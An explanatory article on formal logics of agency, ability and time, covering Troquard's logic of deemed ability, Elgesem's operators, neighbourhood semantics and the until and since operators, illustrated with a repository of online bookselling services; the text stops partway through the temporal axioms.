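# Temporal logics of agency and ability: how to model what an agent can do over time

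## What a logic of ability over time has to represent

Temporal logics of agency and ability are formal languages for reasoning about what agents do, what they are able to do, and how long an ability lasts. Philosophers use them to study action and the open future, and computer scientists use them to study multi-agent systems, which are collections of people and programs that act in one environment and depend on each other. The practical question behind them is whether an agent that did something last week can be counted on to do the same today.

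For the answer to be yes, the deed has to be evidence of an ability, the ability has to have lasted the week, and nothing in between can have ended it. Ordinary propositional logic, in which a sentence is simply true or false, has no vocabulary for these conditions.

Troquard (2019), in *Tracking and managing deemed abilities*, sets the problem in an online repository of services that sell rare media. A client wants two original copies of *Robinson Crusoe*, and the server manager finds three services, σ1, σ2 and σ3, that each offer one. A routine procedure for combining services selects σ1 and σ2 and calls on both. σ1 confirms dispatch, but σ2 apologises. The manager asks why and learns that σ2 keeps no stock and buys its books from σ3 at a discount, and that σ3 has temporarily stopped trading.

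There were three listings but probably only two books. If σ3 had been open, σ1 could have served the client together with either σ2 or σ3. But σ2 and σ3 together would have been one copy short, even though either alone could have supplied one. The manager could hardly have learned this from the listings, because the services write their own. As Troquard points out, a listing may be mistaken, misleading in good faith, or deceptive, and sellers go bankrupt, fall ill and take holidays without warning.

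### Doing and being able

Doing something is an event with a date. Being able to do it is a standing feature of the agent, and it can exist while nothing happens. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), the comparison is with fragility: a glass may be fragile though it never breaks, and a person may have the ability to raise an arm that is hanging at their side. A logic of ability therefore needs separate symbols for the two. "E_G φ" will mean that the group G actually brings it about that φ, and "CAN_G φ" that G counts as able to. (φ, like ψ below, stands for any sentence, and a group may have just one member.)

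"Able" has several senses, and the bookshop example involves most of them. A trained tennis player at the service line, with racquet and ball in hand, has the specific ability to serve because nothing prevents it. An equally good player who is miles from any court and has no racquet still knows how to serve and has done so many times. This player has the general ability without the specific one. σ3 is in the same position during its closure. It still has the general ability to sell books, but an order placed today will not be filled.

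Philosophers disagree about whether general or specific ability is more basic. On one view, a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity. On another, a general ability is having the specific ability across some range of circumstances. A logician doesn't have to settle that dispute but does have to represent the distinction, because there can be evidence for one kind of ability when someone needs the other. For example, last month's sales are evidence of a general ability, but a client who wants the book by Saturday needs the specific one. Troquard compares the notion of ability in his logic with what the philosopher Alfred Mele calls general practical ability, which people attribute to agents who have no opportunity to act at the time, and without a particular occasion in mind.

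σ2 is a stranger case. While σ3 was trading, σ2 really could deliver a copy, but only because of somebody else's shelves. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin calls an ability wide when it depends on the agent's surroundings as well as on its internal make-up, and narrow when the make-up alone suffices. σ2 lost a wide ability without changing in any way itself, and a manager who watched only σ2 would have had no warning.

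Mele also separates simple from intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll a six, since they did it, but that is no reason to expect them to do it again. An intentional ability requires some control over the outcome, though how much is contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the difference may be one of degree, and that one recent author, Matthew Mandelkern, objects to the view that there is a controlled sense of ability at all. Simple ability is much easier to represent in a logic, because we can infer "G was able to do it" from "G did it" without knowing anything about G's mind. But it is a weaker reason to rely on G in the future, since even a seller who once sent the right book by mistake has the simple ability to send it.

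### Time as a line and time as a tree

Arthur Prior began modern temporal logic in the 1950s, largely to think about determinism and human freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) presents its basic model as a set of instants with a relation of earlier and later among them. A sentence such as "σ3 is closed" may be true at one instant and false at another. The basic model leaves open the shape of the ordering.

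Linear time can be drawn as a row of dots from left to right, one for each day that the repository is in business. Each dot has one past and one future. Branching time can be drawn as the same row up to Tuesday, where it forks. On one branch σ3 closes on Wednesday, on the other it stays open, and both branches may fork again later. A dot in this tree may have several possible futures, but it has only one past. The dots are called moments, and a complete path through the tree is called a history, meaning one full course of events. *Branching Time* (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that a very young Saul Kripke suggested the idea to Prior in a letter in 1958.

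The forks represent what can still happen, not what someone doesn't know. If the manager wonders on Tuesday whether σ2 has ever held any stock, that is a doubt about the past, and in a tree every moment has a single past, whatever the manager knows of it. Prior wanted possibilities to be dated in this way, and he thought it a good habit to respond to a claim that something could have happened by asking when.

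In linear time, "the client will have two copies by Saturday" is either true or false on Tuesday. In branching time, it may come true along one history and fail along another, so the logic has to specify when a sentence about what "will" happen is true. Prior worked out two ways to do this. In the version he associated with Peirce, "it will be that φ" is true only if φ comes true in every history through the present moment. In the version he associated with Ockham, a sentence is true or false only relative to one chosen history.

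Troquard treats time as a line and considers the assumption harmless for practical purposes. That seems right for his purpose, which is to reason over a trace, the record of a system's successive states, because those states occurred once and in one order. But a line has no alternative branches, so the structure of time cannot represent what σ3 could have done and did not. All information about unexercised ability has to come from elsewhere in the model.

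### Until, weak until and since

Two operators carry most of the temporal work here. Hans Kamp introduced both in his doctoral dissertation of 1968, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* gives their truth conditions in the strict form, which leaves the present instant out of account:

- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at an instant t if ψ is true at some later instant s, and φ is true at every instant strictly between t and s.
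- φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") is true at t if ψ is true at some earlier instant s, and φ is true at every instant strictly between s and t.

"I will keep trying until I succeed" has the first form. As an example in which the reader can check every entry, suppose σ3 announces its closure on Tuesday, stays closed from Wednesday to Friday, and reopens on Saturday, when the record ends.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat |
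|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ3 announces closure | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| σ3 is closed | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| σ3 reopens | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| closed U reopens | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| closed S announces | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the Tuesday entry for "until", "closed until it reopens" is true even though σ3 is open that day, because the definition concerns only the days strictly between Tuesday and Saturday, and σ3 is closed on all of those. Similarly, "closed since the announcement" is still true on Saturday, when the shop has reopened. To include the present, we have to say "closed now, and closed until it reopens".

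Computer scientists usually prefer a reflexive form, in which the present counts as part of the future, but the strict form can express more. For example, let ⊥ be a sentence that is never true, and suppose time is a line of separate days, each with a next day. In the strict form, ⊥ U ψ means "ψ tomorrow", because it requires ψ on some later day with no days in between, since ⊥ could not be true on any of them. This definition does not work in the reflexive form. Kamp also proved that on continuous strict linear orders, U and S can express every temporal operator that first-order logic can define.

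The familiar tenses come out as special cases. Write ⊤ for a sentence that is always true and ¬ for "not". Then:

- "eventually φ" is Fφ = ⊤ U φ: φ is true at some later instant.
- "always φ", in the future, is Gφ = ¬F¬φ: there is no later instant at which φ is false.
- "at some time in the past φ" is Pφ = ⊤ S φ.
- "φ has always been so" is Hφ = ¬P¬φ.

These are also strict, meaning that they exclude the present instant. In the table, "σ3 will eventually be closed" is false on Friday, even though σ3 is closed that day. At the last instant of a record, Gφ is true for every φ, because there is no later instant at which φ could be false.

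Ordinary "until" requires the awaited event to happen eventually, which often can't be guaranteed. The weak until, φ W ψ, drops this requirement and is short for "φ U ψ, or Gφ". If the table is cut off after Friday, σ3 never reopens within the record, so "closed U reopens" is false on every day. "Closed W reopens" is still true on Tuesday, because σ3 is closed on every day that follows, and still false on Monday, because σ3 is not closed on Tuesday. An ability that lasts until something defeats it may never be defeated, and a logic that used U here would make eventual defeat a condition of having the ability. Troquard's persistence axioms use W for that reason.

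### Operators, and lists of propositions

E and CAN are modal operators. A modal operator attaches to a sentence to form a new one that qualifies it, and the truth of the new sentence may depend on more than whether the original is true now. *From Non-normality to Paranormality* (Jain, 2026) lists the usual readings as necessity and possibility, knowledge and belief, and permission and obligation. F and P are also modal operators, with instants in the role of possible worlds.

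The standard semantics for a modal operator is relational. Arrows run from each state of the model to other states, and □φ ("box φ") is true at a state if φ is true at every state its arrows reach. This works well for "always", where the arrows run to later instants, but badly for ability. If φ and ψ are each true at every state the arrows reach, then so is "φ and ψ", so □φ and □ψ together imply □(φ ∧ ψ). *Non-Normal Modal Description Logics (Extended Version)* (Dalmonte, Mazzullo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a seller who can confirm an order, can confirm it in part, and can reject it. If "can" is a box, it follows that the seller can do all three to one order at once. Reading "does" as a box causes a different problem. Every order is either confirmed or not confirmed at every state the arrows reach, so the customer would count as having made this true of each order, despite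 having had nothing to do with it.

Where being able means being able to guarantee a result, "can" is neither a box nor a diamond, which would read "can φ" as "φ is true at the end of some arrow". A small game in Pacuit (2007), *Neighborhood Semantics for Modal Logic*, shows this. Ann moves left or right, and then Bob moves. If Ann goes left, Bob chooses between outcome o1, where only p is true, and o2, where p and q both are. If Ann goes right, Bob chooses between o3, where both are true, and o4, where only q is. Ann can guarantee p by going left and q by going right, but she cannot guarantee both together. "Ann can" is therefore not a box, because a box that is true of p and of q is also true of "p and q". Ann can also guarantee "o1 or o2" by going left, but she can guarantee neither o1 nor o2, because Bob moves last. "Ann can" is therefore not a diamond, because a diamond that is true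 of an "or" is always true of at least one of its halves.

Neighbourhood semantics, which Dana Scott and Richard Montague developed independently, does away with the arrows. A proposition, in this setting, is a set of states, namely those at which it is true. Each state then comes with a list of propositions, and the operator applies to exactly the ones on the list. In symbols, let W be the set of states and N a function that gives each state w a collection N(w) of subsets of W. Write ‖φ‖ for the set of states at which φ is true. Then

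□φ is true at w if and only if ‖φ‖ is a member of N(w).

Here the box stands for whichever operator the list belongs to. Suppose there are three states. A copy reaches the client in good time in w1, arrives late in w2, and has not arrived in w3. Let the list for "σ1 can" at w3 contain only the set {w1, w2}. Then it is true at w3 that σ1 can get a copy to the client, because "a copy arrives" is true in exactly w1 and w2. It is false that σ1 can get it there in good time, because {w1} is not on the list. It is also false that σ1 can make it the case that a copy either arrives or does not, because the set of all three states is not on the list.

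If two sentences are true in exactly the same states, they pick out the same set, so the operator applies to both or to neither. The logic with this as its only modal rule is called **E** (unrelated to the agency operator), and Jain describes it as the smallest classical modal logic. Any further principle is a condition on the lists, which the modeller may impose or leave out. For the operator of doing, one would require every set on a state's list to contain that state, since what an agent brings about is true. One would not impose this condition for ability, because in the example σ1 can deliver a copy at w3, where none has arrived.

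Troquard's models use this device several times. At each state, every group has one list of what it counts as able to bring about, and further lists of the abilities that the situation confirms or disconfirms. Each model assigns a state to every instant on a timeline, so the lists can change from one instant to the next.

This freedom has a drawback. Pacuit recalls that for about fifteen years after 1971, logicians studied these systems mainly for their mathematical interest, with apparently no applications or guiding intuitions about what the neighbourhoods were for. A list records that σ2 can deliver a book, but not why it can. Troquard acknowledges this limitation in his own logic before he adds time to it.

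### Where the list comes from

A proposition can also be added to the list on the basis of past events. Troquard takes this approach, drawing on the philosopher Michael Ayers, who credits Hume with the idea that people mostly discover abilities from experience. In what Troquard calls deemed ability, an agent counts as able from the time an event confirms the ability until another event disconfirms it. These events need not be performances. Depending on the application, they may include signing a contract, a registration, a ban or a medical certificate. Whether the agent counts as able depends on what the system's manager knows and considers relevant.

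The alternative is to derive ability from a model of the choices open to everyone involved. STIT ("seeing to it that") logics do this on a tree, where an agent's choice narrows the possible futures. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) uses a concurrent game structure, which specifies the actions open to each agent in each state and the state that follows from every combination of them. A group is able to achieve something if it has a strategy that guarantees it. The group need not have succeeded before, and having or lacking an ability today does not by itself imply anything about yesterday or tomorrow.

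A correct game structure would have served the bookshop better. It would have included σ2's purchase from σ3 as a move, and so would have shown that σ2 could not deliver with σ3 closed. But the manager had only the sellers' own listings, and a game structure built from those would have given σ2 a winning strategy it did not have. A track record would not have prevented the failed order either, because if σ2 had delivered before, it would have counted as able until the apology. The record does, however, offer a rule for what to do next. The manager can count the apology as evidence against σ2 and stop attributing the ability to it, without first finding out where σ2 gets its books.

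## Choosing operators for doing and for being able

The sentence E_G φ specifies a group and a result but not the method. "σ1 posts the book" becomes "σ1 brings it about that the book is on its way", which is also true if σ1 used a courier. The idea dates back to the eleventh century, when St Anselm studied the formal properties of *facere*, Latin for "to do", according to Segerberg's history of the logic of action, *Getting Started* (1992). In the twentieth century, Stig Kanger needed an operator for doing to analyse rights. On his analysis, one person has a claim on another when the other shall see to it that something is so. Two of his students, Lars Lindahl and Ingmar Pörn, extended this work in books published in 1977, and Dag Elgesem's 1993 doctoral thesis treated doing and ability together.

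E_G φ contains only a group and a result, so it combines easily with operators for obligation or knowledge and can be nested inside another E. Governatori and Rotolo (2005), in *On the Axiomatisation of Elgesem's Logic of Agency and Ability*, acknowledge that the means sometimes matter and that this language cannot express them.

### Four principles of doing

Most logics of "bringing it about" share four principles. A theorem, in what follows, is a sentence that the principles suffice to prove.

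- No tautologies: ¬E_G ⊤. σ1 does not bring it about that the parcel has either arrived or not arrived.
- Success: E_G φ → φ. If σ1 brings it about that the client has a copy, then the client has a copy.
- Agglomeration: (E_G φ ∧ E_G ψ) → E_G (φ ∧ ψ). If σ1 brings it about that the book is on its way and that the client has a receipt, then σ1 brings it about that the book is on its way and the client has a receipt.
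- Equivalence: if φ ↔ ψ is a theorem, then so is E_G φ ↔ E_G ψ. Whoever brings it about that the parcel is sealed and stamped brings it about that it is stamped and sealed.

No tautologies holds because an agent can only bring about what was avoidable. If σ1 had behaved differently, the parcel would still have either arrived or not. On Agglomeration, Governatori and Rotolo point out that two separate actions add up to one joint result only if the agent performs them at the same time, which logics of this kind assume. If σ1 posts the book on Monday and issues the receipt on Tuesday, the two E-sentences may never be true together, and then Agglomeration does not apply.

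Success already implies that nobody brings about a contradiction, so a separate principle is unnecessary. Replacing φ in Success with ⊥, the sentence that is never true, gives E_G ⊥ → ⊥. Since ⊥ is false, E_G ⊥ must be false too, so ¬E_G ⊥ is a theorem.

The converse of Agglomeration says that whoever brings about "φ and ψ" also brings about φ and brings about ψ. Adding it would imply that nobody ever brings anything about. Suppose E_G φ is true. Since φ is equivalent to φ ∧ ⊤, E_G (φ ∧ ⊤) is also true by Equivalence. The converse of Agglomeration then implies E_G ⊤, which contradicts No tautologies.

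### Why doing is not a kind of necessity

An ordinary necessity operator obeys Agglomeration and, with a suitable accessibility relation, Success. It fails as an operator for doing because it also applies to every tautology and to every logical consequence of anything it applies to.

Sergot (2008), in *The logic of unwitting collective agency*, defines an operator of this sort for a system that moves from state to state. A result is "necessary for how x acts" if it occurs in every transition that starts from the same state and in which x does the same thing. Anything unavoidable, such as the sunrise, also meets this condition, so Sergot defines "brings it about" separately.

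Ruling out tautologies does not solve the problem with consequences. "The letter is in the post" implies "the letter is in the post or in the fire", so with a necessity operator, someone who brings about the first also brings about the second. Troquard, in *Reasoning about coalitional agency and ability in the logics of "bringing-it-about"* (2014), rejects this inference because he takes agency to be goal-directed, and the goal here was to post the letter.

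The same inference matters when one agent works through another. Suppose σ2 brings it about that σ3 brings it about that the client has a copy. By Success, σ3 does bring this about, so the client has a copy. If E applied to all consequences of what an agent brings about, σ2 would also count as bringing it about that the client has a copy. Brian Chellas accepted that conclusion, in line with the legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. Elgesem rejected it, arguing that we don't normally treat someone as the agent of a result when another agent intervenes in the causal chain. For applications that need a compromise, Troquard suggests crediting the result to the two agents as a group. The four principles do not imply Chellas's conclusion, so the modeller can choose whether to accept it. In the bookshop, Elgesem's option looks safer, because a manager who credits σ2 with σ3's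 deliveries will overestimate what σ2 can do alone.

Pörn's approach was to build the operator for doing out of two necessity operators. EASSS's *Logics of agency* (2018), a set of slides from a summer school on agent systems, gives the definition. Agent a brings it about that φ if two conditions are met:

- φ is true in every hypothetical situation in which a does at least as much as a actually does.
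- φ is false in at least one situation in which a does the opposite of everything a actually does.

Tautologies fail the second condition because they are never false, but other consequences may pass it. "In the post or in the fire" passes if the letter is still lying on the desk in at least one opposite situation. It is also unclear what the opposite of posting a letter would be, let alone the opposite of everything a person is doing. The philosopher Terence Horgan objected in 1979 that Pörn had not explained this, and Segerberg also found the intuitive significance of the semantics "not altogether clear".

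Neighbourhood semantics avoids the question by simply listing the sets of states that a group brings about. The equivalence principle then holds automatically, and the other three principles become conditions on the list. The set of all states is never on it, every set on it contains the present state, and the overlap of any two sets on it is also on it. But the list gives no reason for its entries, whereas Pörn at least tried to give one.

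### Why being able is not a kind of possibility

If doing is not necessity, ability might still be possibility: G is able to bring about φ if there is some possible state, of the right kind, in which G does. The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in the 1970s that no choice of "the right kind" can make this work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his example. Given a pack of cards, Kenny has the ability to pick out on request a card that is either red or black. He does not have the ability to pick out a red card on request, or a black one. (The cards are of course face down.)

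If ability were possibility, Kenny would be able to do something whenever there is a possible state in which he does it. He is able to pick a red or black card, so there would be a possible state in which he picks one. That card would be either red or black, so he would be able to pick a red card or able to pick a black one. He has neither ability, so ability is not possibility.

The argument holds whichever states count as possible, so choosing them more carefully does not help. The problem is the principle ◇(φ ∨ ψ) → (◇φ ∨ ◇ψ), which is a theorem even of K, the weakest of the standard modal logics. Moving to K does answer Kenny's second objection, about a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once. Kenny concluded that "ability is not any kind of possibility".

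In *On the Logic of Ability* (1988), Mark Brown replied that possible states can still model ability if we group them into clusters. An action settles some matters and leaves others open, so it corresponds to a cluster of states, one for each way things might turn out. An agent can bring it about that φ if φ is true in every state of some relevant cluster. Drawing from a full pack gives a cluster of 52 states, one for each card. "The card is red or black" is true in all 52, so Kenny can bring that about. "The card is red" is true in only 26 of them and "the card is black" in the other 26, so he can bring about neither if no other available action fixes the colour.

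Brown's definition thus has a "there is" followed by an "every", like the earlier game between Ann and Bob. Brown also has a weaker operator, which only requires φ to be true in some state of some cluster. In that sense, Kenny might draw a red card.

This solves the problem with the cards, but Brown's "can" still extends to consequences, because if φ is true throughout a cluster, so is everything that φ implies. *Dynamic Modality in a Possible Worlds Framework* (2012) illustrates this with an example adapted from Benjamin Schnieder. Susan has a gun and is standing in front of Tim, the last Tasmanian tiger. She can bring it about that the species is extinct. But "the species is extinct" amounts to "Tim is dead, and so is every other Tasmanian tiger". So on Brown's account, Susan can bring it about that every other Tasmanian tiger is dead, though she had no part in their deaths.

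One could reply that Susan was never able to bring about extinction, only to finish what earlier hunters had begun. This seems fair, but it doesn't cover tautologies, which raise the same problem. A tautology is true throughout every cluster, so on Brown's definition anyone who can do anything can bring about every tautology. Kenny thought this wrong. In a passage that Governatori and Rotolo quote, he grants that the President of the United States has the power to destroy Moscow, but denies that the President has the power to bring it about that Moscow either is or is not destroyed.

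In *Ability and Possibility* (2020), Wolfgang Schwarz still defends the classical analysis of ability as possibility. He argues that statements about ability are ambiguous. On one reading an accidental performance is enough, and on another the agent needs something more. Schwarz holds that the classical analysis can accommodate both readings if the context of conversation can impose further restrictions. Someone specifying a computer system has no such context to rely on and must write the restrictions into the model.

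### Elgesem's ability operator

Elgesem's operator for ability will appear here as C_G φ, to keep it apart from CAN_G φ, which depends on past events. It obeys four principles:

- ¬C_G ⊤. Nobody is able to bring about a tautology.
- ¬C_G ⊥. Nobody is able to bring about a contradiction.
- E_G φ → C_G φ. Whoever brings something about is able to.
- Equivalence, as for E.

Ability does not satisfy Success, since an agent may have an ability without using it. It does not satisfy Agglomeration either, since a seller who can confirm an order and can reject it cannot do both at once. These principles also do not imply that an agent who can draw a red or black card either can draw a red one or can draw a black one. "The drawn card is red or black" is not a tautology, because it is false if nobody draws.

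The table compares the candidates, with X standing for the operator at the head of each column.

| | □ | ◇ | Brown's "can" | E | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X⊤ may be true | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| If φ implies ψ, Xφ implies Xψ | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Xφ and Xψ imply X(φ ∧ ψ) | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| X(φ ∨ ψ) implies Xφ or Xψ | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Xφ implies φ | in some logics | no | no | yes | no |

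Most entries in the column for C are principles that the system rejects. Within the system, only the principle that doing implies being able can establish an ability. Elgesem defends this principle with an account of doing that draws on Gerd Sommerhoff's theory of goal-directed behaviour and Harry Frankfurt's idea that an agent guides what it does. On this view, an agent brings something about when it exercises control towards a goal, and it must have control to exercise it. The agent need not be aware of the goal or have formed an intention.

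Elgesem's example is Bob Beamon, who jumped 8.90 metres in the long jump at the 1968 Olympics. Beamon probably did not intend to jump exactly that far, but he was exercising control towards a goal, and Elgesem thinks it would be wrong to deny that he had the ability to do it that day, even if he never did it again. C applies to Beamon and, at the other extreme, to a lion in a zoo that is able to catch zebras but never gets the opportunity.

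The axioms do not require control, and Sergot uses "brings it about" for accidents as well. In his example, two agents stand at opposite ends of a table with a vase on it, and the vase falls and breaks when only one of them lifts its end. An agent may bring about the breakage, in Sergot's sense, without knowing that there was a vase or another agent. If a modeller reads E in this way and keeps the principle that doing implies being able, then C means very little, only the simple ability to do whatever one in fact does. Frederic Fitch derived "does" implies "can do" in a logic of 1963. Segerberg suspects that Kenny would have rejected this principle, unless he denied that a lucky throw is something the player "does". A modeller therefore has to decide what counts as doing before deciding whether to accept the principle.

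Elgesem defined the operators for doing and being able using the same selection function. For each state w and each result, the function selects the states in which the agent realises the ability it has at w to bring about that result. At w, the agent is able to bring about the result if the function selects at least one state, and actually brings it about if w is one of them. Doing therefore implies being able. Elgesem also required that the result be true in every selected state.

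Elgesem claimed that his axioms were complete for these models, meaning that they prove every sentence that is true throughout all of the models, and he sketched a proof. Governatori and Rotolo found that the axioms were incomplete because they did not include ¬C_G ⊥, which is true in all the models. A contradiction is true in no state, so the selection function cannot pick out a state in which the agent realises it, and the agent is therefore not able to bring it about.

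Governatori and Rotolo showed that Elgesem's original axioms cannot prove ¬C_G ⊥ by building a neighbourhood model with a single state. In this model, the list of what the agent does is empty, and the list of what the agent is able to do contains only the empty set of states. All of Elgesem's axioms hold. Those about doing hold because the agent does nothing, and the axiom that the agent is not able to bring about ⊤ holds because the set containing the single state is not on the second list. But ⊥ is true in no state, so it corresponds to the empty set, which is on the second list, and the agent is therefore able to bring about a contradiction. Governatori and Rotolo add ¬C_G ⊥ as an axiom and prove that the enlarged system is complete.

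They also describe readings of C on which the extra axiom would be a mistake. A legislator can draft a law that requires people both to smoke and not to smoke. A programmer can write an instruction that divides by zero, although the machine can't execute it. If C means the power to draft or write, it may cover contradictory results. This reason for leaving out the axiom doesn't apply to selling books.

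### Groups, and how hard the reasoning is

Elgesem's logic concerns individuals. Troquard's 2014 paper extends it to groups, partly with repositories of web services in mind. The principles above carry over with G as any set of agents, and the empty group has no abilities (¬C_∅ φ). To decide how the actions and abilities of different groups are related, Troquard looks for counterexamples to the obvious suggestions.

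One suggestion is that whatever a group brings about, every larger group that includes it also brings about. Lindahl had argued against this because it implies that if σ1 delivers a book, so does {σ1, σ3}, and so does σ1 together with anyone else in the world. Yet when a group brings something about, each member should have contributed.

Another suggested principle, that separate groups can pool their abilities, conflicts with ¬C_G ⊥ when the groups have opposing abilities. Under this principle, if G1 is able to bring about φ and G2 is able to bring about ψ, then the two together are able to bring about "φ and ψ". Suppose Ann is able to turn the light on and Bill is able to turn it off. Then together they would be able to have it both on and off, which ¬C_G ⊥ forbids. To keep both principles, one would have to say that if Ann is able to turn the light on, Bill is not able to turn it off.

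Pooling what groups actually do avoids that contradiction, since both results are true. But it may invent a shared goal. Troquard's example comes from Led Zeppelin. If Page and Plant write "Immigrant Song", and Page, Plant and Jones write "Black Dog", it does not follow that the three of them wrote both songs. What Troquard accepts is a principle that leads from doing to ability:

(E_G1 φ ∧ E_G2 ψ) → C_G1∪G2 (φ ∧ ψ)

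Here G1∪G2 is the group containing the members of both. If σ1 and σ3 each deliver a copy at the same time, together they are able to deliver two. The groups may overlap, because both could not have succeeded at once if a shared member's actions had conflicted. When the two groups are the same and the two results are the same, C reduces to "doing implies being able". C is also the only one of these principles that connects different groups, so without it each non-empty group behaves just like a new individual.

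Troquard proves that the resulting system is complete and gives algorithms for deciding whether a sentence is satisfiable, meaning true in at least one state of at least one model. For the logic of individual agency, the procedure first guesses which parts of the sentence are true and then checks the guess against the axioms:

- If E_a ψ is true, ψ must be true as well, and ¬ψ must be satisfiable, or else ψ would be a tautology.
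- If E_a ψ1, …, E_a ψk are true and E_a ψ is false, then "ψ1 and … and ψk" must not be equivalent to ψ. The procedure checks that one could be true without the other.

For example, the sentence "a brings it about that the letter is in the post, and a does not bring it about that it is in the post or in the fire" is satisfiable, so the logic does not force the unwanted inference. The first check succeeds because the letter might not have been in the post. The second succeeds because, if the letter is in the fire and not in the post, "in the post or in the fire" is true and "in the post" is false.

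Each check calls the same procedure on a sentence with fewer nested operators, so the procedure always ends. The logics of individual agency, of individual agency and ability, and of group agency and ability can all be decided in polynomial space (PSPACE), meaning the memory needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the sentence's length. The time needed may still grow much faster. Troquard thought there were good reasons to believe these upper bounds are tight but did not prove that more efficient algorithms are impossible.

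### An ability with no past or future

Suppose σ1 delivers a book on Monday and does nothing on Tuesday. On Monday C is true, because doing implies being able. On Tuesday the axioms allow C to be true or false. C may also be true of a seller that has never delivered anything, without any reason for it in the model. According to Troquard, the logic guarantees an ability only when the group is now bringing about the result, or when groups that together make up that group are now bringing about the parts of the result. He adds that "after" has no meaning in this theory or in any earlier logic of bringing-it-about.

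This is a serious limitation for the bookshop manager, because the guarantee covers only the delivery a seller is already making, and the manager wants to know about the next one. Troquard's later logic of deemed ability therefore puts the operators on a timeline.

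## Stating that an ability lasts until it is defeated

In the logic of deemed ability, a delivery on Monday still counts in the seller's favour on Tuesday. Besides CAN_G φ ("G counts as able to bring about φ"), the logic has operators for two kinds of evidence. CONF_G φ means that the present situation confirms this ability, and DISC_G φ means that the present situation disconfirms it. The modeller decides which events have these effects. Troquard connects the three operators by five principles:

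- Confirmation: if the present situation confirms that G is able to bring about φ, then G counts as able to.
- Disconfirmation: if the present situation disconfirms that G is able to bring about φ, then G does not count as able to.
- Lasting ability: if G counts as able, it continues to do so unless and until a disconfirmation occurs.
- Lasting inability: if G does not count as able, this remains so unless and until a confirmation occurs.
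- Origin: if G counts as able, then either there is a confirmation now, or there was one in the past and G has counted as able ever since.

According to Troquard, a modeller who accepts these principles only has to specify the confirmations and disconfirmations. Together with the order of the instants, these determine who counts as able to do what, and when. He presents this as a way to avoid metaphysical debate about what an ability is. The logic itself avoids that debate, but the modeller still faces similar questions when deciding, for example, whether one lucky sale confirms an ability.

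### The logic of a single moment

Confirmation and Disconfirmation concern one instant at a time, so Troquard can state them without temporal operators:

- CONF_G φ → CAN_G φ
- DISC_G φ → ¬CAN_G φ

The only other principle at this stage is the equivalence rule from the logic of doing, applied here to CAN, CONF and DISC.

A situation therefore cannot both confirm and disconfirm the same ability. If CONF_G φ and DISC_G φ were both true, CAN_G φ would be true by Confirmation and false by Disconfirmation. This affects how finely the modeller has to divide time. Suppose the record has one entry per day, and σ1 delivers a copy of *Robinson Crusoe* in the morning but fails to deliver another in the afternoon. If the manager treats the delivery as confirming an ability and the failure as disconfirming it, no model fits that day. The manager needs either shorter instants or a rule about which event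 takes priority.

The models use the neighbourhood semantics described earlier. At each state w, every group G has one list of propositions for each operator: dabl(w)(G) for CAN, conf(w)(G) for CONF and disc(w)(G) for DISC. Two conditions on the lists correspond to the two axioms:

- If a proposition is in conf(w)(G), it is also in dabl(w)(G).
- If a proposition is in disc(w)(G), it is not in dabl(w)(G).

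In the earlier example, a copy reaches the client in good time in w1, arrives late in w2, and has not arrived in w3. If σ1 signs a delivery contract at w3, and the manager counts this as confirming that σ1 can get a copy to the client, then {w1, w2} is in conf(w3)(σ1). It must therefore be in dabl(w3)(σ1) and cannot be in disc(w3)(σ1). The set {w1}, delivery in good time, may also be in dabl(w3)(σ1), even if nothing at w3 confirms or disconfirms that ability.

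The theorems of this system are exactly the sentences true at every state of every static model. Troquard describes the completeness proof as routine.

Troquard deliberately kept the principles few. A situation may confirm that G can bring about φ, and that G can bring about ψ, without confirming that G can bring about both. He remarks that a principle ruling this out would suit many practical purposes, but he omits it to give modellers more freedom. Modelling a bookshop requires that freedom, because ability does not satisfy Agglomeration.

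The operators can also be nested. CAN_G CONF_H φ means that G counts as able to bring about a situation that confirms H's ability. This could describe an inspector who can certify a seller.

Like Elgesem's logic, the static logic concerns only the present, so it cannot explain where an ability came from. The sentence CAN_G φ ∧ ¬CONF_G φ is consistent, which means σ1 may count as able on a day with no evidence.

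### Adding a timeline

Finger and Gabbay (1992), in *Adding a Temporal Dimension to a Logic System*, distinguish two ways to describe a changing system. The internal way is to make each component depend on time, for example by giving every predicate an extra argument for the date. The external way is to take a snapshot of the whole system at each instant, describe each snapshot in the original logic, and relate the snapshots with temporal operators. This requires no knowledge of the original logic's internal workings. Their method applies to any logic that extends ordinary propositional logic, and Troquard applies it to his static logic.

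A model of the combined logic has a set of instants T, linearly ordered by <, and a function g that assigns to each instant t a static model with one state marked as current. CAN_σ1 φ is true on Tuesday exactly when it is true at the marked state of g(Tuesday). "Until" and "since" keep their strict meanings.

The snapshots for different days may have entirely different sets of states, so a persistence condition can't check whether a set on Monday's list is still on Tuesday's. It has to compare the truth of sentences instead. This can have an odd effect when a snapshot has too few states. Suppose every copy that arrives in Monday's model is a first edition. "A copy arrives" and "a first edition arrives" are then true in the same states, so a confirmation that σ1 can deliver a copy is also a confirmation that it can deliver a first edition. If abilities persist, σ1 will still count as able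 to deliver first editions on Tuesday, even if Tuesday's model has states where only a cheap reprint arrives. The modeller can avoid this by including, from the start, states where a copy arrives but a first edition does not.

The axioms of the combined logic are the axioms of temporal logic, together with every theorem of the static logic. The temporal axioms come from John Burgess, who proved them complete for linear time in 1982, and from Ming Xu, who simplified the system in 1988. Most of them come in mirror-image pairs, one for the future and one for the past, where the second results from exchanging U with S and G with H. One such pair is

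- q U p → (q ∧ (q U p)) U p
- q S p → (q ∧ (q S p)) S p

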